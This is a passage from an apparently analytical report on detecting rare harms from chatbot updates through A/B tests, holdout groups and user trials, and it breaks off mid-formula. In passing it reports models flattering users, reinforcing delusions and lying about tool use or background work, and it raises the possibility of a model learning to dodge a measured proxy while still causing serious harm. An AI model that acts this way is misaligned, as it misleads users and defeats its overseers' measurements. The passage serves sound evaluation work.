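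The agreement between the two measurements is encouraging, but OpenAI gave no confidence interval or absolute rate for the live result, as with its figures on replies to distressed users. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If it used the same or a similar grader for the A/B tests, some of the measured improvement may be due to flattery that the grader missed.

OpenAI measured more related harms in later releases, and by GPT-5.1 it had added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests. Like the earlier 2026 cards, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports no increase online in bad replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, despite a worse offline result on self-harm. None of these measures the rate of sycophancy, and a model can flatter a user's business plan without affecting any of them.

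OpenAI's promise to treat behaviour as a reason to block a launch has also left room for judgement. The company released GPT-5.1 Instant despite its worse results on emotional reliance. Usage also remained a company goal. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo that set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

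Outside tests suggest that sycophancy has neither grown steadily nor disappeared. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared ratings of flattery and agreement across models and found no substantial upward trend. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models in 390 conversations designed to provoke sycophancy. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of them and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 64.4%. These rates are a poor guide to normal traffic, but 94% of the failures the researchers cited came after the model's first reply, so a grader needs to see more than the start of a conversation.

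### What approval metrics catch

OpenAI still has good reasons to collect approval data. It says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users quickly notice when a model refuses a harmless request, ignores the question or writes code that does not run. A developer who looked only at harm metrics could give a perfect score to a model that refused everything.

Complaints can also be used to build better tests. OpenAI tests new models on past conversations in which users reported factual errors. On that test, individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those of its predecessor, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims. The test includes only mistakes that users noticed, and users who believe a false compliment have no reason to report it.

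A harm metric can be misleading if it covers only one kind of failure. *FIGS* included 110 conversations in which the user deserved validation. When the researchers instructed the models to prioritise accuracy, GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failures fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, but its failures to give deserved validation rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failures to give deserved validation rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A developer tracking only sycophancy would see a large improvement but miss the rise in withheld validation.

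Expert testers' impressions can also mislead. Some of OpenAI's testers were more worried about the April model's tone and style than about sycophancy, and a new style can feel wrong just because it is unfamiliar. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Over 100 updates they would raise 35 alarms, 27 of them false. Blocking a launch after every alarm would hold back those 27 sound updates, but ignoring every alarm would let through the eight faulty updates that testers had noticed.

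A team can instead investigate each alarm by writing a grader for the behaviour that worries the testers and running it on conversations from the A/B test. If sycophancy had risen from 2% to 4% of replies, an accurate grader would find about 40 cases in 2,000 replies from the old version and 80 in 2,000 from the new one, a difference too large to be due to chance.

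## How large a comparison must be

When sycophancy occurs in 2% of replies, 2,000 replies from each version are enough to detect a doubling. All 20 behaviours that OpenAI tracked in its replay study were much rarer than 2%. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 in live use mirrored, reinforced or escalated delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in about 5 of every 100,000 turns. An A/B test needs about 470,000 turns from each version to detect a doubling of that rate, and about 33 million to detect a 10% rise.

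### The sample-size formula

Suppose a behaviour occurs at rate *p*<sub>1</sub> with the old version and *p*<sub>2</sub> with the new one, and a team grades *n* turns from each. The observed difference between the rates will vary by chance from one sample to the next. The typical size of that variation, its standard error, is

√([*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)]/*n*).

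For rare behaviour, 1 − *p* is almost exactly 1, so this simplifies to √((*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>)/*n*).

At the usual 5% significance level, the team reports a difference only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. An update with no effect would cross that line 5% of the time. But if the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed one would fall short of the line half the time. To reach 80% statistical power (the probability of detecting a real difference), the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting the difference equal to 2.80 standard errors, squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives the number of turns per group:

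*n* = 7.85(*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>)/(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

Medical researchers use the same arithmetic to plan studies. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes, lists the two multipliers. *Genetic background and immune response in paracoccidioidomycosis*, a review of genes and a fungal infection, gives the formula with the 1 − *p* terms.

The constant 7.85 reflects the error rates the team is willing to accept. *The experimental design of postmortem studies* gives a value of 14.88 for 1% significance and 90% power, which nearly doubles the sample. The sum in the numerator represents chance variation. The difference in the denominator is squared, so detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many turns.

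For a rise from 5 to 10 per 100,000, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.00015/0.00005², or about 470,000 turns per group. For a rise from 5 to 5.5, it gives about 33 million. As the table shows, detecting a doubling always takes about 24 harmful replies in the old version's group, however many turns that requires.

| Rise in the harm | Cases needed with the old version | Turns per group, from 5 per 100,000 | Turns per group, from 1 in 10 million |
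|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 | 470,000 | 235 million |
| 50% | 79 | 1.6 million | 785 million |
| 10% | 1,650 | 33 million | 16.5 billion |
| 1% | 158,000 | 3.2 billion | 1.6 trillion |

These figures are minimums because they assume a perfect grader, independent turns and a single look at the results. A team that checks every day needs a stricter threshold. A grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would raise the number of turns needed from 470,000 to about 8.3 million because of false flags.

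Williams and colleagues' samples were too small to show whether replies that reinforced delusional or similar beliefs became more common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The measured rate rose by nearly half, from 3.5 to 5.2 per 100,000, but these rates are based on only about 7 and 36 cases. The difference is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. Detecting a rise of that size reliably would take about 2.4 million turns from each version.

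The formula also works when each user counts once. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This figure counts distress, not harm done by a model, so it serves here only as an illustration. If an update caused a relative rise of 5% in an outcome with that weekly rate, a test would need about 9.2 million users per group to detect it. Detecting a 1% rise would take about 225 million per group. Among 1.2 billion weekly users, those rises would mean about 42,000 and 8,400 more people a week. A service of that size could test for the 5% rise with less than 1% of its users in each group, but a service with 10 million users would have too few to run that test.

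### When one group is much smaller

A staged rollout rarely divides users evenly. If the old version's group is *k* times the size of the new one's, the number of turns needed from the new version is

*n*<sub>new</sub> = 7.85(*p*<sub>2</sub> + *p*<sub>1</sub>/*k*)/(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)².

With 1% of users on the new version and 99% on the old, *k* is 99 and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the new version. Detecting a rise from 5 to 5.5 per 100,000 then takes about 17 million turns from the new version instead of 33 million. A larger comparison group would hardly reduce that number.

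Assuming for now that turns are independent, a 1% test on the imagined service with 100 million turns a day would take about 17 days to collect enough turns. An even split would collect 33 million from each version in about 16 hours, but it would expose half the users at once and produce about 165 extra harmful replies, compared with 87 over the whole 1% test.

Williams and colleagues found that it is risky to save time by comparing the new version with last month's conversations. For the median behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of that variation. Comparing both versions over the same period avoids the problem.

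### Turns from the same user

A person who believes that a neighbour is sending coded messages may raise the subject in every conversation, so twenty replies to that person tell a developer less than one reply to each of twenty people. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which the sample has to grow:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of turns per user and *ρ* is the correlation between turns from the same user. For a rare harm, *ρ* is close to the probability that, if one reply to a user is bad, another randomly chosen reply to that user is also bad. With 20 turns per user and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8. Detecting the doubling would then take about 2.3 million turns per group, from about 113,000 users, instead of 470,000 turns from 24,000 users.

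Surgeons face the same problem when they place several electrodes in each patient. In an example from *Sample size calculations based on a difference in medians*, ten electrodes per patient and a correlation of 0.2 raise the required number of electrodes from 32 to 90 per group. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations between 0 and 0.20, though results for students in a class may not apply well to chatbot replies. The correlation should be near zero for a fault that affects replies at random, but it could be very high for one that recurs throughout a conversation, such as the idle-session fault in Claude Code.

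Ignoring the correlation also causes false alarms. With a design effect of 4.8, the true standard error is about 2.2 times the one the team calculates. An update with no effect would then appear significant about 37% of the time instead of 5%.

Heavy users increase the design effect. Suppose 90 people send 10 messages each and 10 people send 110 each. The simple average is 20 messages per person, but the average is 65 when each person is weighted by the number of messages they sent. With *ρ* at 0.2, the design effect is 13.8 if *m* is 65, but a team that used the simple average would calculate only 4.8.

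Running a test for longer mostly adds turns from the same people. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* recommends focusing more on the number of clusters (here, users) than on the size of each. As *m* grows, the information from a group approaches that of (number of users)/*ρ* independent turns. The imagined service's 1% group has 100,000 users, so with *ρ* at 0.2 it can never provide more information than 500,000 independent turns. The 17-day test for a 10% rise would therefore be too small however long it ran. Splitting all 10 million users evenly would still give the equivalent of at most 25 million independent turns per group, short of the 33 million required.

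A team can avoid the correction by measuring the share of users who receive at least one bad reply, or by grading one random turn per user, but neither method adds users to the comparison. The same formula applies when a developer randomises whole companies or households, with *m* as the number of observations in each.

### Testing twenty harms at once

Testing all 20 behaviours on OpenAI's list also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an update changes none of them and a team runs an independent test of each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A change in any one behaviour then has to be significant at the 0.25% level, which requires a difference of 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96.

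The stricter threshold raises the constant in the formula from 7.85 to 14.9, so detecting the doubling takes about 900,000 turns per group instead of 470,000. If the team keeps the old sample size, its power to detect the doubling falls from 80% to 41%. Accepting more missed harms to avoid false alarms can be a mistake in a safety test, because a false alarm leads to some investigation, while a missed harm reaches everyone at full release.

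The team can instead keep the 5% threshold and repeat the test for any behaviour that crosses it, using users who were not in the original comparison. If the update has not changed any of 20 behaviours, the team should expect one false alarm, and a repeat would have a 1 in 40 chance of confirming it in the same direction. A real doubling would be detected in both tests 64% of the time, compared with 41% for the corrected test. Repeating the test takes more time and exposes a second group of people to the new version.

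### Adjusting for past behaviour

Companies that run many A/B tests often reduce chance variation by adjusting for what users did before the test. Deng, Xu and colleagues, in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, introduced a method called CUPED. If *Y* is a user's outcome during the test and *X* is the same measure beforehand, CUPED replaces *Y* with

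*Y* − *θ*(*X* − average *X*), where *θ* = cov(*X*, *Y*)/var(*X*).

Random assignment makes the two groups alike beforehand, so the adjustment doesn't change the expected difference between them. It multiplies the variance by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between *X* and *Y*. On Microsoft's search engine, Bing, the adjustment cut the variance by about 50%, which halves the number of users needed. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, which is plausible for a habit such as how often someone searches.

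Rare harms have much weaker correlations from one week to the next. Suppose 0.07% of users have an event each week, and 30% of those who had one last week have another this week. The correlation is about 0.3, so CUPED removes 9% of the variance and reduces the number of users needed per group from 9.2 million to about 8.4 million. If only 10% have another event, CUPED removes 1%. If the update causes a behaviour that no earlier version had, every user's pre-update count is zero and CUPED removes none of the variance.

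Predicting more accurately who is at risk does not help much either. *Machine Learning for Variance Reduction in Online Experiments* (2021) reports that a model using many facts about each user cut variance by a further 19% on average, and by 50% or more for some measures. But suppose such a model perfectly identified the 1% of users among whom all the events occur. Each of those users would still have only a 7% chance of an event in a given week, so adjusting for the model's predictions would remove only 7% of the variance. Most of the variance comes from which of those users have an event, which the model cannot predict.

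Lin and Crespo (2024), in *Variance reduction combining pre-experiment and in-experiment data*, supplement data from before the test with data collected during it, which often correlates more strongly with the outcome and can also cover new users, who have no history. But the update may have changed the data collected during the test. If a warmer model makes people talk for longer and the longer conversations lead to dependence, adjusting for conversation length would hide part of the harm.

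### Looking where the harm is concentrated

A team can also restrict the comparison to people at higher risk. This helps most when the update affects only them. Suppose the harm occurs in 5 of every 100,000 turns overall, and half of all cases come from a group that produces 1% of the traffic. The rate in that group is then 250 per 100,000. If an update doubles the group's rate and changes nothing elsewhere, the overall rate rises to 7.5 per 100,000. Detecting the change takes about 1.6 million turns per version across all traffic, but only about 9,400 per version within the group.

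The service must still handle about 940,000 turns of ordinary traffic to collect 9,400 from a group that produces 1% of it. Restricting the test to that group mainly helps by leaving far fewer replies to grade, so the team can use better graders. If the update raises the rate by the same proportion everywhere, the restriction still saves grading work but gives no statistical advantage, because it discards the cases outside the group.

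The team has to choose the group of vulnerable users using data from before the test. If it selects people who discuss their mental health during the test, an update that encourages such conversations will change who is in the group. But past data will miss people having their first manic episode, and using it means identifying vulnerable people from their private conversations.

### Commoner behaviours as early signs

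Another approach is to measure a more common behaviour that tends to precede or accompany the harm. A model that confirms delusions probably also validates questionable beliefs in milder ways. If the milder behaviour occurs in 500 of every 100,000 turns, a test can detect a 10% rise with about 330,000 turns per version instead of 33 million. OpenAI uses difficult test conversations for a similar reason. Models often fail them, so a few hundred replies can show a change that would take millions of replies to detect in live traffic.

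An early sign like this is useful only if it still rises and falls with the harm after an update, and the data from Williams and colleagues include several cases where related measures did not move together. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of disallowed sexual content fell from 69.4 to 53.0 per 100,000 turns, while the much rarer category of such content involving minors rose from 2.4 to 9.4. A team that used the common category to predict the rare one would have wrongly expected the rare one to fall.

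Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, two kinds of lies about what the model is doing changed in opposite directions. Lying about tools became three times as common, while false claims to be working in the background fell by about half, from 16.0 to 8.3 per 100,000. Results on difficult prompts can also mislead. GPT-5.1 failed more of the prompts about violent wrongdoing than GPT-5 did (4.1% against 1.8%), but its failure rate in live use was lower.

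Training can make a milder behaviour a poor predictor of serious harm. If engineers train a model to avoid the most serious failures, those may disappear while the milder behaviour stays as common as before. Worse, a model can learn to avoid the milder behaviour that the team measures and still produce the serious harm. A developer can check an early sign against past releases, but with a handful of major updates a year, it has few chances to learn whether the sign and the harm rise and fall together.

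### Replaying the same prompts through both versions

In an A/B test, some of the variation comes from the two groups asking different questions. Replay can remove it by giving identical prompts to both versions. A prompt on which both fail, or neither does, reveals no difference between them. If *b* is the share of prompts on which only the new version fails and *c* the share on which only the old one does, the number of prompts needed is about

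*n* = 7.85(*b* + *c*)/(*b* − *c*)².

Suppose the old version fails on 5 of every 100,000 prompts and the new one on 5.5, and they share 4.5 of those failures. Then *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.5 per 100,000, and the team needs about 4.7 million prompts, instead of the 33 million turns per group needed without pairing. If the versions share no failures, *b* is 5.5 and *c* is 5, and pairing saves nothing. Pairing therefore helps much more when particular prompts reliably cause the failure than when ordinary prompts occasionally get a bad reply.

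Both versions have to answer in the same simulated environment, because comparing the new model's replayed replies with the old model's live ones would mix the effect of the update with the simulation errors that distorted OpenAI's forecasts.

### What a test without a significant difference rules out

A test with 100,000 turns per version would miss a doubling in harmful responses from 5 to 10 per 100,000 turns about three times in four. Smaller tests are more likely to miss a real increase, so if a developer treats "no significant increase" as a pass, testing an update less makes it easier to release.

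An upper confidence bound avoids this by giving the largest rise compatible with the data. Suppose the old version produces 50 cases in a million turns and the new version produces 55. The difference is 5 cases per million, with a standard error of √(50 + 55), or about 10.2. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 5 + 1.645 × 10.2, or about 22 per million. The team can then report that it has ruled out a rise larger than that. For the imagined service, a rise at that limit would still mean about 2,200 more harmful replies a day.

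A non-inferiority test turns the bound into a rule for release. Before the test, the team sets a margin, the largest rise it will tolerate. The new version passes only if the upper bound falls below the margin, so it will usually fail if the test is too small. With a baseline of 5 per 100,000 and a margin of 1 per 100,000, a version that is truly no worse has an 80% chance of passing if each group has about 6.2 million turns. Halving the margin raises the number of turns needed in each group to about 25 million. Choosing the margin means deciding how much harm is acceptable, since a margin of 1 per 100,000 would allow the imagined service another 1,000 harmful replies a day.

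Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how Spotify combines such tests. They show that when a change has to pass every non-inferiority test, the team does not need a stricter significance level for each, because one lucky result cannot get a bad change released. But a harmless change also has to pass every test. If the tests are independent and each has 80% power, it passes all of them less than 11% of the time with ten tests and about 1% of the time with 20.

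The correction for testing several harms divides the acceptable 20% chance of rejecting a sound update among the tests. With 20 harms, each test needs 99% power, which raises the sample for a margin of 1 per 100,000 from 6.2 million to about 16 million turns per group. A developer with less traffic has to accept wider margins, test fewer harms or reject many sound updates.

Spotify also runs deterioration tests, which check for a significant worsening in each measure. These do need a stricter significance level, because any one of them can block a release. The two kinds of test can give conflicting results. With 100 million turns per group, a rise from 5 to 5.5 per 100,000 would be highly significant, but the upper bound on the increase, about 0.7 per 100,000, would be within a margin of 1. Spotify's rule would block this change because it fails the deterioration test.

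## Holdout groups and harms that take weeks to appear

A test can be large enough to detect a rare reply and still end too soon to detect dependence that takes two months to develop. By the time such a harm appears, the update has usually reached everyone, and the developer can compare the new version only with figures from before the release.

Last month's figures are a poor guide to what would have happened without the update. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often vary more under a single model than between successive ones, although the largest changes came with a new model. Comparing against last month can therefore reveal a very large change, but it is unreliable for detecting one of ordinary size.

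GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance about two and a half times as often as GPT-5.2, a difference far too large to be chance. But the GPT-5.2 conversations date from 11 December to 31 January, and the GPT-5.4 conversations from two weeks in March. Lonely people may use a chatbot differently over Christmas, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the change came from the model. If OpenAI had kept a random group of users on GPT-5.2 through March, it could have compared the two models over the same weeks.

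### Building and reading a holdout

The developer chooses the holdout group at random before the release, typically by converting each account's identifier into a random-looking number and holding back the accounts with, say, the lowest 1% of numbers. Each account then gets the same version every time its owner signs in. Assigning versions by conversation would not work, because a slow harm builds up in a person over what may be hundreds of conversations.

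The team also decides in advance how long the comparison will run and which outcomes to measure, so that nobody can end it when the results happen to look good. *SQR* (2018), a guide to staged experiments, warns that most long-term holdouts end "without any learning". It recommends them only when a team has a strong reason to think that users will respond differently over time. A team testing for dependence on a chatbot has such a reason.

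Suppose a developer tracks the share of accounts that show signs of heavy emotional attachment each week, with 100,000 accounts in each group.

| Weeks since the update | Holdout group | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% | 0.15% | None |
| 4 | 0.18% | 0.20% | 0.02 points |
| 12 | 0.20% | 0.28% | 0.08 points |

The difference at four weeks could easily be chance, but the difference at twelve weeks is more than three standard errors. Attachment also rose in the holdout group, perhaps because winter was coming. A developer without that group would attribute the full rise of 0.13 points to the update and overstate its effect by more than 60%.

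Each account's weeks in the table start from the day it switched to the update. In a staged rollout, some people switch a month before others, so a single calendar week would mix new users of the update with experienced ones. Accounts in the holdout never switch, so the developer assigns each one a nominal switching date from the rollout schedule.

A holdout can also span several updates. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* describes this as a way to measure the total effect of everything a company has released. Datadog, which sells software for such tests, describes a typical design that withholds all the changes from 1% to 5% of traffic and gives another 1% to 5% only the changes the company decided to keep. Everyone else takes part in the ordinary A/B tests, including tests of changes that turn out badly, so comparing them with the holdout would measure the effect of the kept changes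 less accurately.

The combined effect of several updates can hide a harmful one. If a release in March raises heavy attachment by 40% and one in June lowers it by 30%, the net change is a 2% decrease. To measure each release separately, the developer needs a new holdout group each time and has to keep another old version running for that group.

### Long experiments at online platforms

Social networks and streaming services have run such comparisons for years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects published results and the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. In some of its examples, the early result was seriously misleading.

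| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some checks on low-quality posts for a random group | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the holdout after three months |
| Pinterest added badges | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% |
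| Pandora changed the number of advertisements | Measured at two months | Up to more than twice as large after a year |

Most of the experts nevertheless thought that effects rarely change direction. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, a team would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. That is good evidence for ordinary product changes, but less reassuring for chatbots. Sigerson and colleagues found reversals concentrated in a few areas, including changes to the quality of content, and flattery, like clickbait, pleases people at first. Teams also tend to end obviously bad experiments early, so they have few long observations of harmful changes.

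Most platforms run short tests and assume that the early effect will last. The experts said this works poorly for rare events and radical product changes. It cannot detect a harm that begins in the sixth week, because there is no early effect to extrapolate.

All the outcomes in the table concern activity or the effect of advertising. If a chatbot holdout measured only daily use, growing dependence would look like a success. The review mentions that similar problems may arise with chatbots but lists no long-term chatbot holdout. OpenAI's published A/B results for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were early measurements, and its system cards give no figures for the same users months later.

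### Trials of prolonged chatbot use

The best public evidence on slow harms comes from trials with recruited volunteers. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

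The researchers found no significant effects of the assigned conditions, although an earlier version of the paper had reported some. The trial could have missed modest effects because each of the three modes had only about 327 people. With groups that size, a simple comparison of two modes has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread between people), and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. With holdout groups of 100,000, the same comparison could detect a difference about 17 times smaller.

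A trial by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford came closer to comparing model versions (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). The researchers altered the internal activity of one Llama model to make five variants, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one variant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

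In the first session, people rated the warmer variants 11 percentage points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points. Sadness at the end of conversations increased in every group, and it increased faster with the warmer variants. Much of that increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. A one-week A/B test would have measured the warmer variants when they were near their most appealing and missed most of the growth in attachment.

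*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week trial with 1,364 participants that also varied the model's behaviour. Participants who discussed personal problems with a sycophantic model rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those given a neutral model. They did not spend less time with other people, so a measure of social activity would not have shown a difference.

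Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead asked 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either one day or 14, and used software to block more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by about 0.1 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, even though 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. The effect was larger for people with older accounts, but did not depend on daily time spent with AI. If that pattern holds, a trial that introduces new users to a chatbot could understate its effect on established users.

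The evidence on whether chatbots affect loneliness is mixed. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found that three weeks with a companion chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness compared with playing word games. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, describes a larger experiment from the research network CESifo that followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks and found that chatbot conversations may leave people lonelier.

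The 2026 trials are hardly longer than the 2025 ones. Zhao and colleagues' study lasted five weeks, including the follow-up. Some studies last a year, such as the one Hedrih (2026) describes in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness*, but that study only observed what people chose to do. It found that lonely people turned to chatbots and that this use might then make them lonelier. Without random assignment, it is hard to separate the effect of loneliness on chatbot use from the effect of chatbot use on loneliness.

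None of these trials compared successive releases of a product. Fang and colleagues randomised ways of using a chatbot, and Zhao and colleagues randomised how long people went without one. The other trials gave people a task or a specially built variant. Increased use is one of the main ways an update could cause harm, and several trials ruled it out by prescribing how often people should talk to the model. If a warmer version makes people talk for three hours a day instead of one, a trial that asks everyone to talk for ten minutes will not show it.

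The trials are also far too small to detect effects on delusions. At the rate OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT users, Kirk and colleagues' trial would have included one or two people with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Only a developer has enough users to test whether a new version makes delusions last longer, for example by counting the accounts in which the model reinforces the same belief week after week.

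Dependence is easier to study but hard to define. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found that researchers either adapt scales designed for other technologies, such as smartphones, or write their own. Some of these scales may not distinguish emotional dependence from relying on a chatbot to get work done, so a holdout comparison could show a rise in "dependence" because the new version is better at work tasks such as editing spreadsheets.

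### What breaks a holdout

Random assignment keeps the comparison fair only while people stay in their groups. Someone with separate accounts for home and work may have the old version on one and the new version on the other, and mixing is more common in products that let users choose a model. If 10% of each group ends up using the other group's version, the measured effect shrinks to 80% of its true size, and the developer needs about 56% more users to detect it. Comparing everyone by the version they were assigned understates the effect, but it is safer than removing the people who switched. Those most attached to the old version may be the most eager to get it back, so removing them could bias the comparison.

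Memory can also carry one version's influence into the other. ChatGPT can draw on past conversations, so an account that tested a flattering model in May may still have those conversations to draw on when it joins a holdout in June. Kirk and colleagues randomly varied whether the model had access to a participant's earlier chats and found no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people thought it was. But users change too, and in Zhao and colleagues' trial, the difference in loneliness was still present two weeks after people were free to use AI again. A developer should therefore draw a new holdout from accounts that have not recently been in a related test, or at least balance those accounts between the groups.

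Users who leave are harder to deal with, because the update can affect who leaves. Suppose each group contains 1,000 very lonely people, and neither version changes how lonely anyone is. Over three months, 400 of them give up the old version but only 100 give up the new, warmer one. Among the accounts still active, the new version then has 900 lonely users and the old one has 600. The update appears to have increased the number of lonely users by half, when it has only kept lonely people from leaving. An update can also look safer than it is if the people it harms stop using it and drop out of the data.

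The developer can keep counting users who leave, but its logs do not record how they are doing, and surveys reach only some of them. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of Character.AI users, only 439 of 1,182 participants responded again about a year later. Zhao and colleagues had their comparison group go one day without AI, partly to keep dropout similar in the two groups, but 76% of the people who had stopped using AI for two weeks answered the final survey, compared with 66% of the comparison group. This gap makes the lasting effect on loneliness less certain than the effect during the trial.

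Long holdouts also take up user traffic and delay product changes, as *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) points out. With a language model, the developer must also pay to keep a full copy of the old weights on specialised hardware, even if the holdout is only 1% of users. Engineers must preserve the old system prompt and tools too, because changing them would give the holdout a version that nobody had used before.

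The next update may also arrive before the comparison ends. OpenAI's samples of GPT-5.1 traffic begin on 12 November 2025, and those of GPT-5.2 begin on 11 December. A twelve-week comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 would still have had eight weeks to run by then. OpenAI could have kept a second group on GPT-5.1, which would have meant serving three models at once, or moved that group to GPT-5.2 and measured the combined effect of both updates. Either result would have come too late to stop GPT-5.1, but it could still have shaped later models.

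### The ethics of experiments on users

In 2014, a Facebook researcher and two academics published an experiment on 689,003 users. For a week in 2012, the company had reduced the number of positive or negative posts that some of them saw. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote very slightly less positive ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts wrote very slightly more positive ones. The company had relied on its general data policy for consent. After a public outcry, the journal's editor published an expression of concern about whether participants had been able to consent or opt out.

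Facebook's defenders pointed out that it constantly adjusted everyone's feed, usually without publishing the effects on users. The same argument supports holdouts. A company that gives an untested update to every user exposes more people than one that withholds it from 1% of them, and learns less about the update's effects. The argument is strongest when the developer does not know which version is better. Medical researchers call this uncertainty equipoise and generally require it before they randomly assign patients to treatments. If engineers already suspect that an update encourages dependence, waiting twelve weeks to see whether it does is much harder to defend than fixing the model first.

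A holdout also keeps improvements from the people in it. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update to GPT-5 improved replies to people in distress. If it had held the update back from 1% of its 800 million weekly users, eight million people would have stayed on the older version, including about 5,600 a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Facebook's two-year holdout had a milder version of this problem because it left a random group with weaker protection against clickbait. A developer can avoid the worst cases by giving urgent safety fixes to both groups. The holdout then no longer measures the effect of those fixes, but it still tests the rest of the update.

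Academic researchers ask for people's consent before enrolling them in a trial. Kirk and colleagues obtained ethics board approval and informed consent, and monitored participants' welfare continuously. But asking for consent changes who takes part. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the most dependent users. A chatbot company could instead tell all its users that it runs holdouts and let them leave at any time, while still counting those who leave in their original group. This gives users less say than informed consent does, but more than Facebook gave its users in 2012. The approach is weakest for children and people in crisis, but if the developer exempts them from the holdout, it won't learn how the update affects them over time.

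## Interference between users

A/B tests and holdout groups depend on the no-interference assumption, which is that what happens to a user depends only on which version that user has. Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, cites a farming example from the statistician Donald Rubin, in which rain washes fertiliser from one plot onto its neighbour. If the neighbour is supposed to be untreated, the comparison understates the fertiliser's effect, because both plots grow better.

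Random assignment doesn't prevent interference between users, because people who use different versions of a chatbot still work together, write to each other and compete for the same jobs.

### How an update reaches people who do not have it

Interference happens most simply when users pass on what the model writes. For example, someone with the new version asks for a summary of a contract, gets one with an invented clause, and emails it to a colleague on the old version, who acts on it. The developer counts the colleague in the comparison group, so this harm makes the old version look worse.

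In shared documents and group chats, the old version may have to continue from text that the new version wrote. If the new version invents a clause in a summary and a colleague asks the old version to draft a reply based on it, the old version will probably repeat the clause, and a grader may count that as the old version's failure. When people assigned to different versions share a single chatbot in a group chat, some of them will get a version they were not assigned.

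Misuse techniques also spread between users. A person who finds a jailbreak while using the new version may post it online, where users of both versions try it. If it works equally well on both, misuse rises by the same amount in each group and the A/B test shows no difference, even though nobody would have found the technique without the update.

Users may also compete with each other. If a new version writes better job applications, applicants who have it may take interviews from those who don't. Once everyone has it, employers will still offer the same number of interviews.

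The two versions may run on the same servers. If the new one writes longer replies, it can slow the service and cause requests from both groups to time out or go to a weaker backup model. A developer may also pool feedback from both groups and use it to train later models or to update a misuse filter that protects both versions.

All of these are plausible, but no one seems to have published a measurement of interference from a language-model update. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026), a mathematical study of how to compare interactive language models, assumes that different users' conversations are independent. Li acknowledges in a footnote that this can be wrong if users learn from each other, or if the model's replies to one person depend on its earlier conversations with others.

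### How much harm the comparison misses

Suppose that a user's harm rate is

*a* + *bZ* + *gp*,

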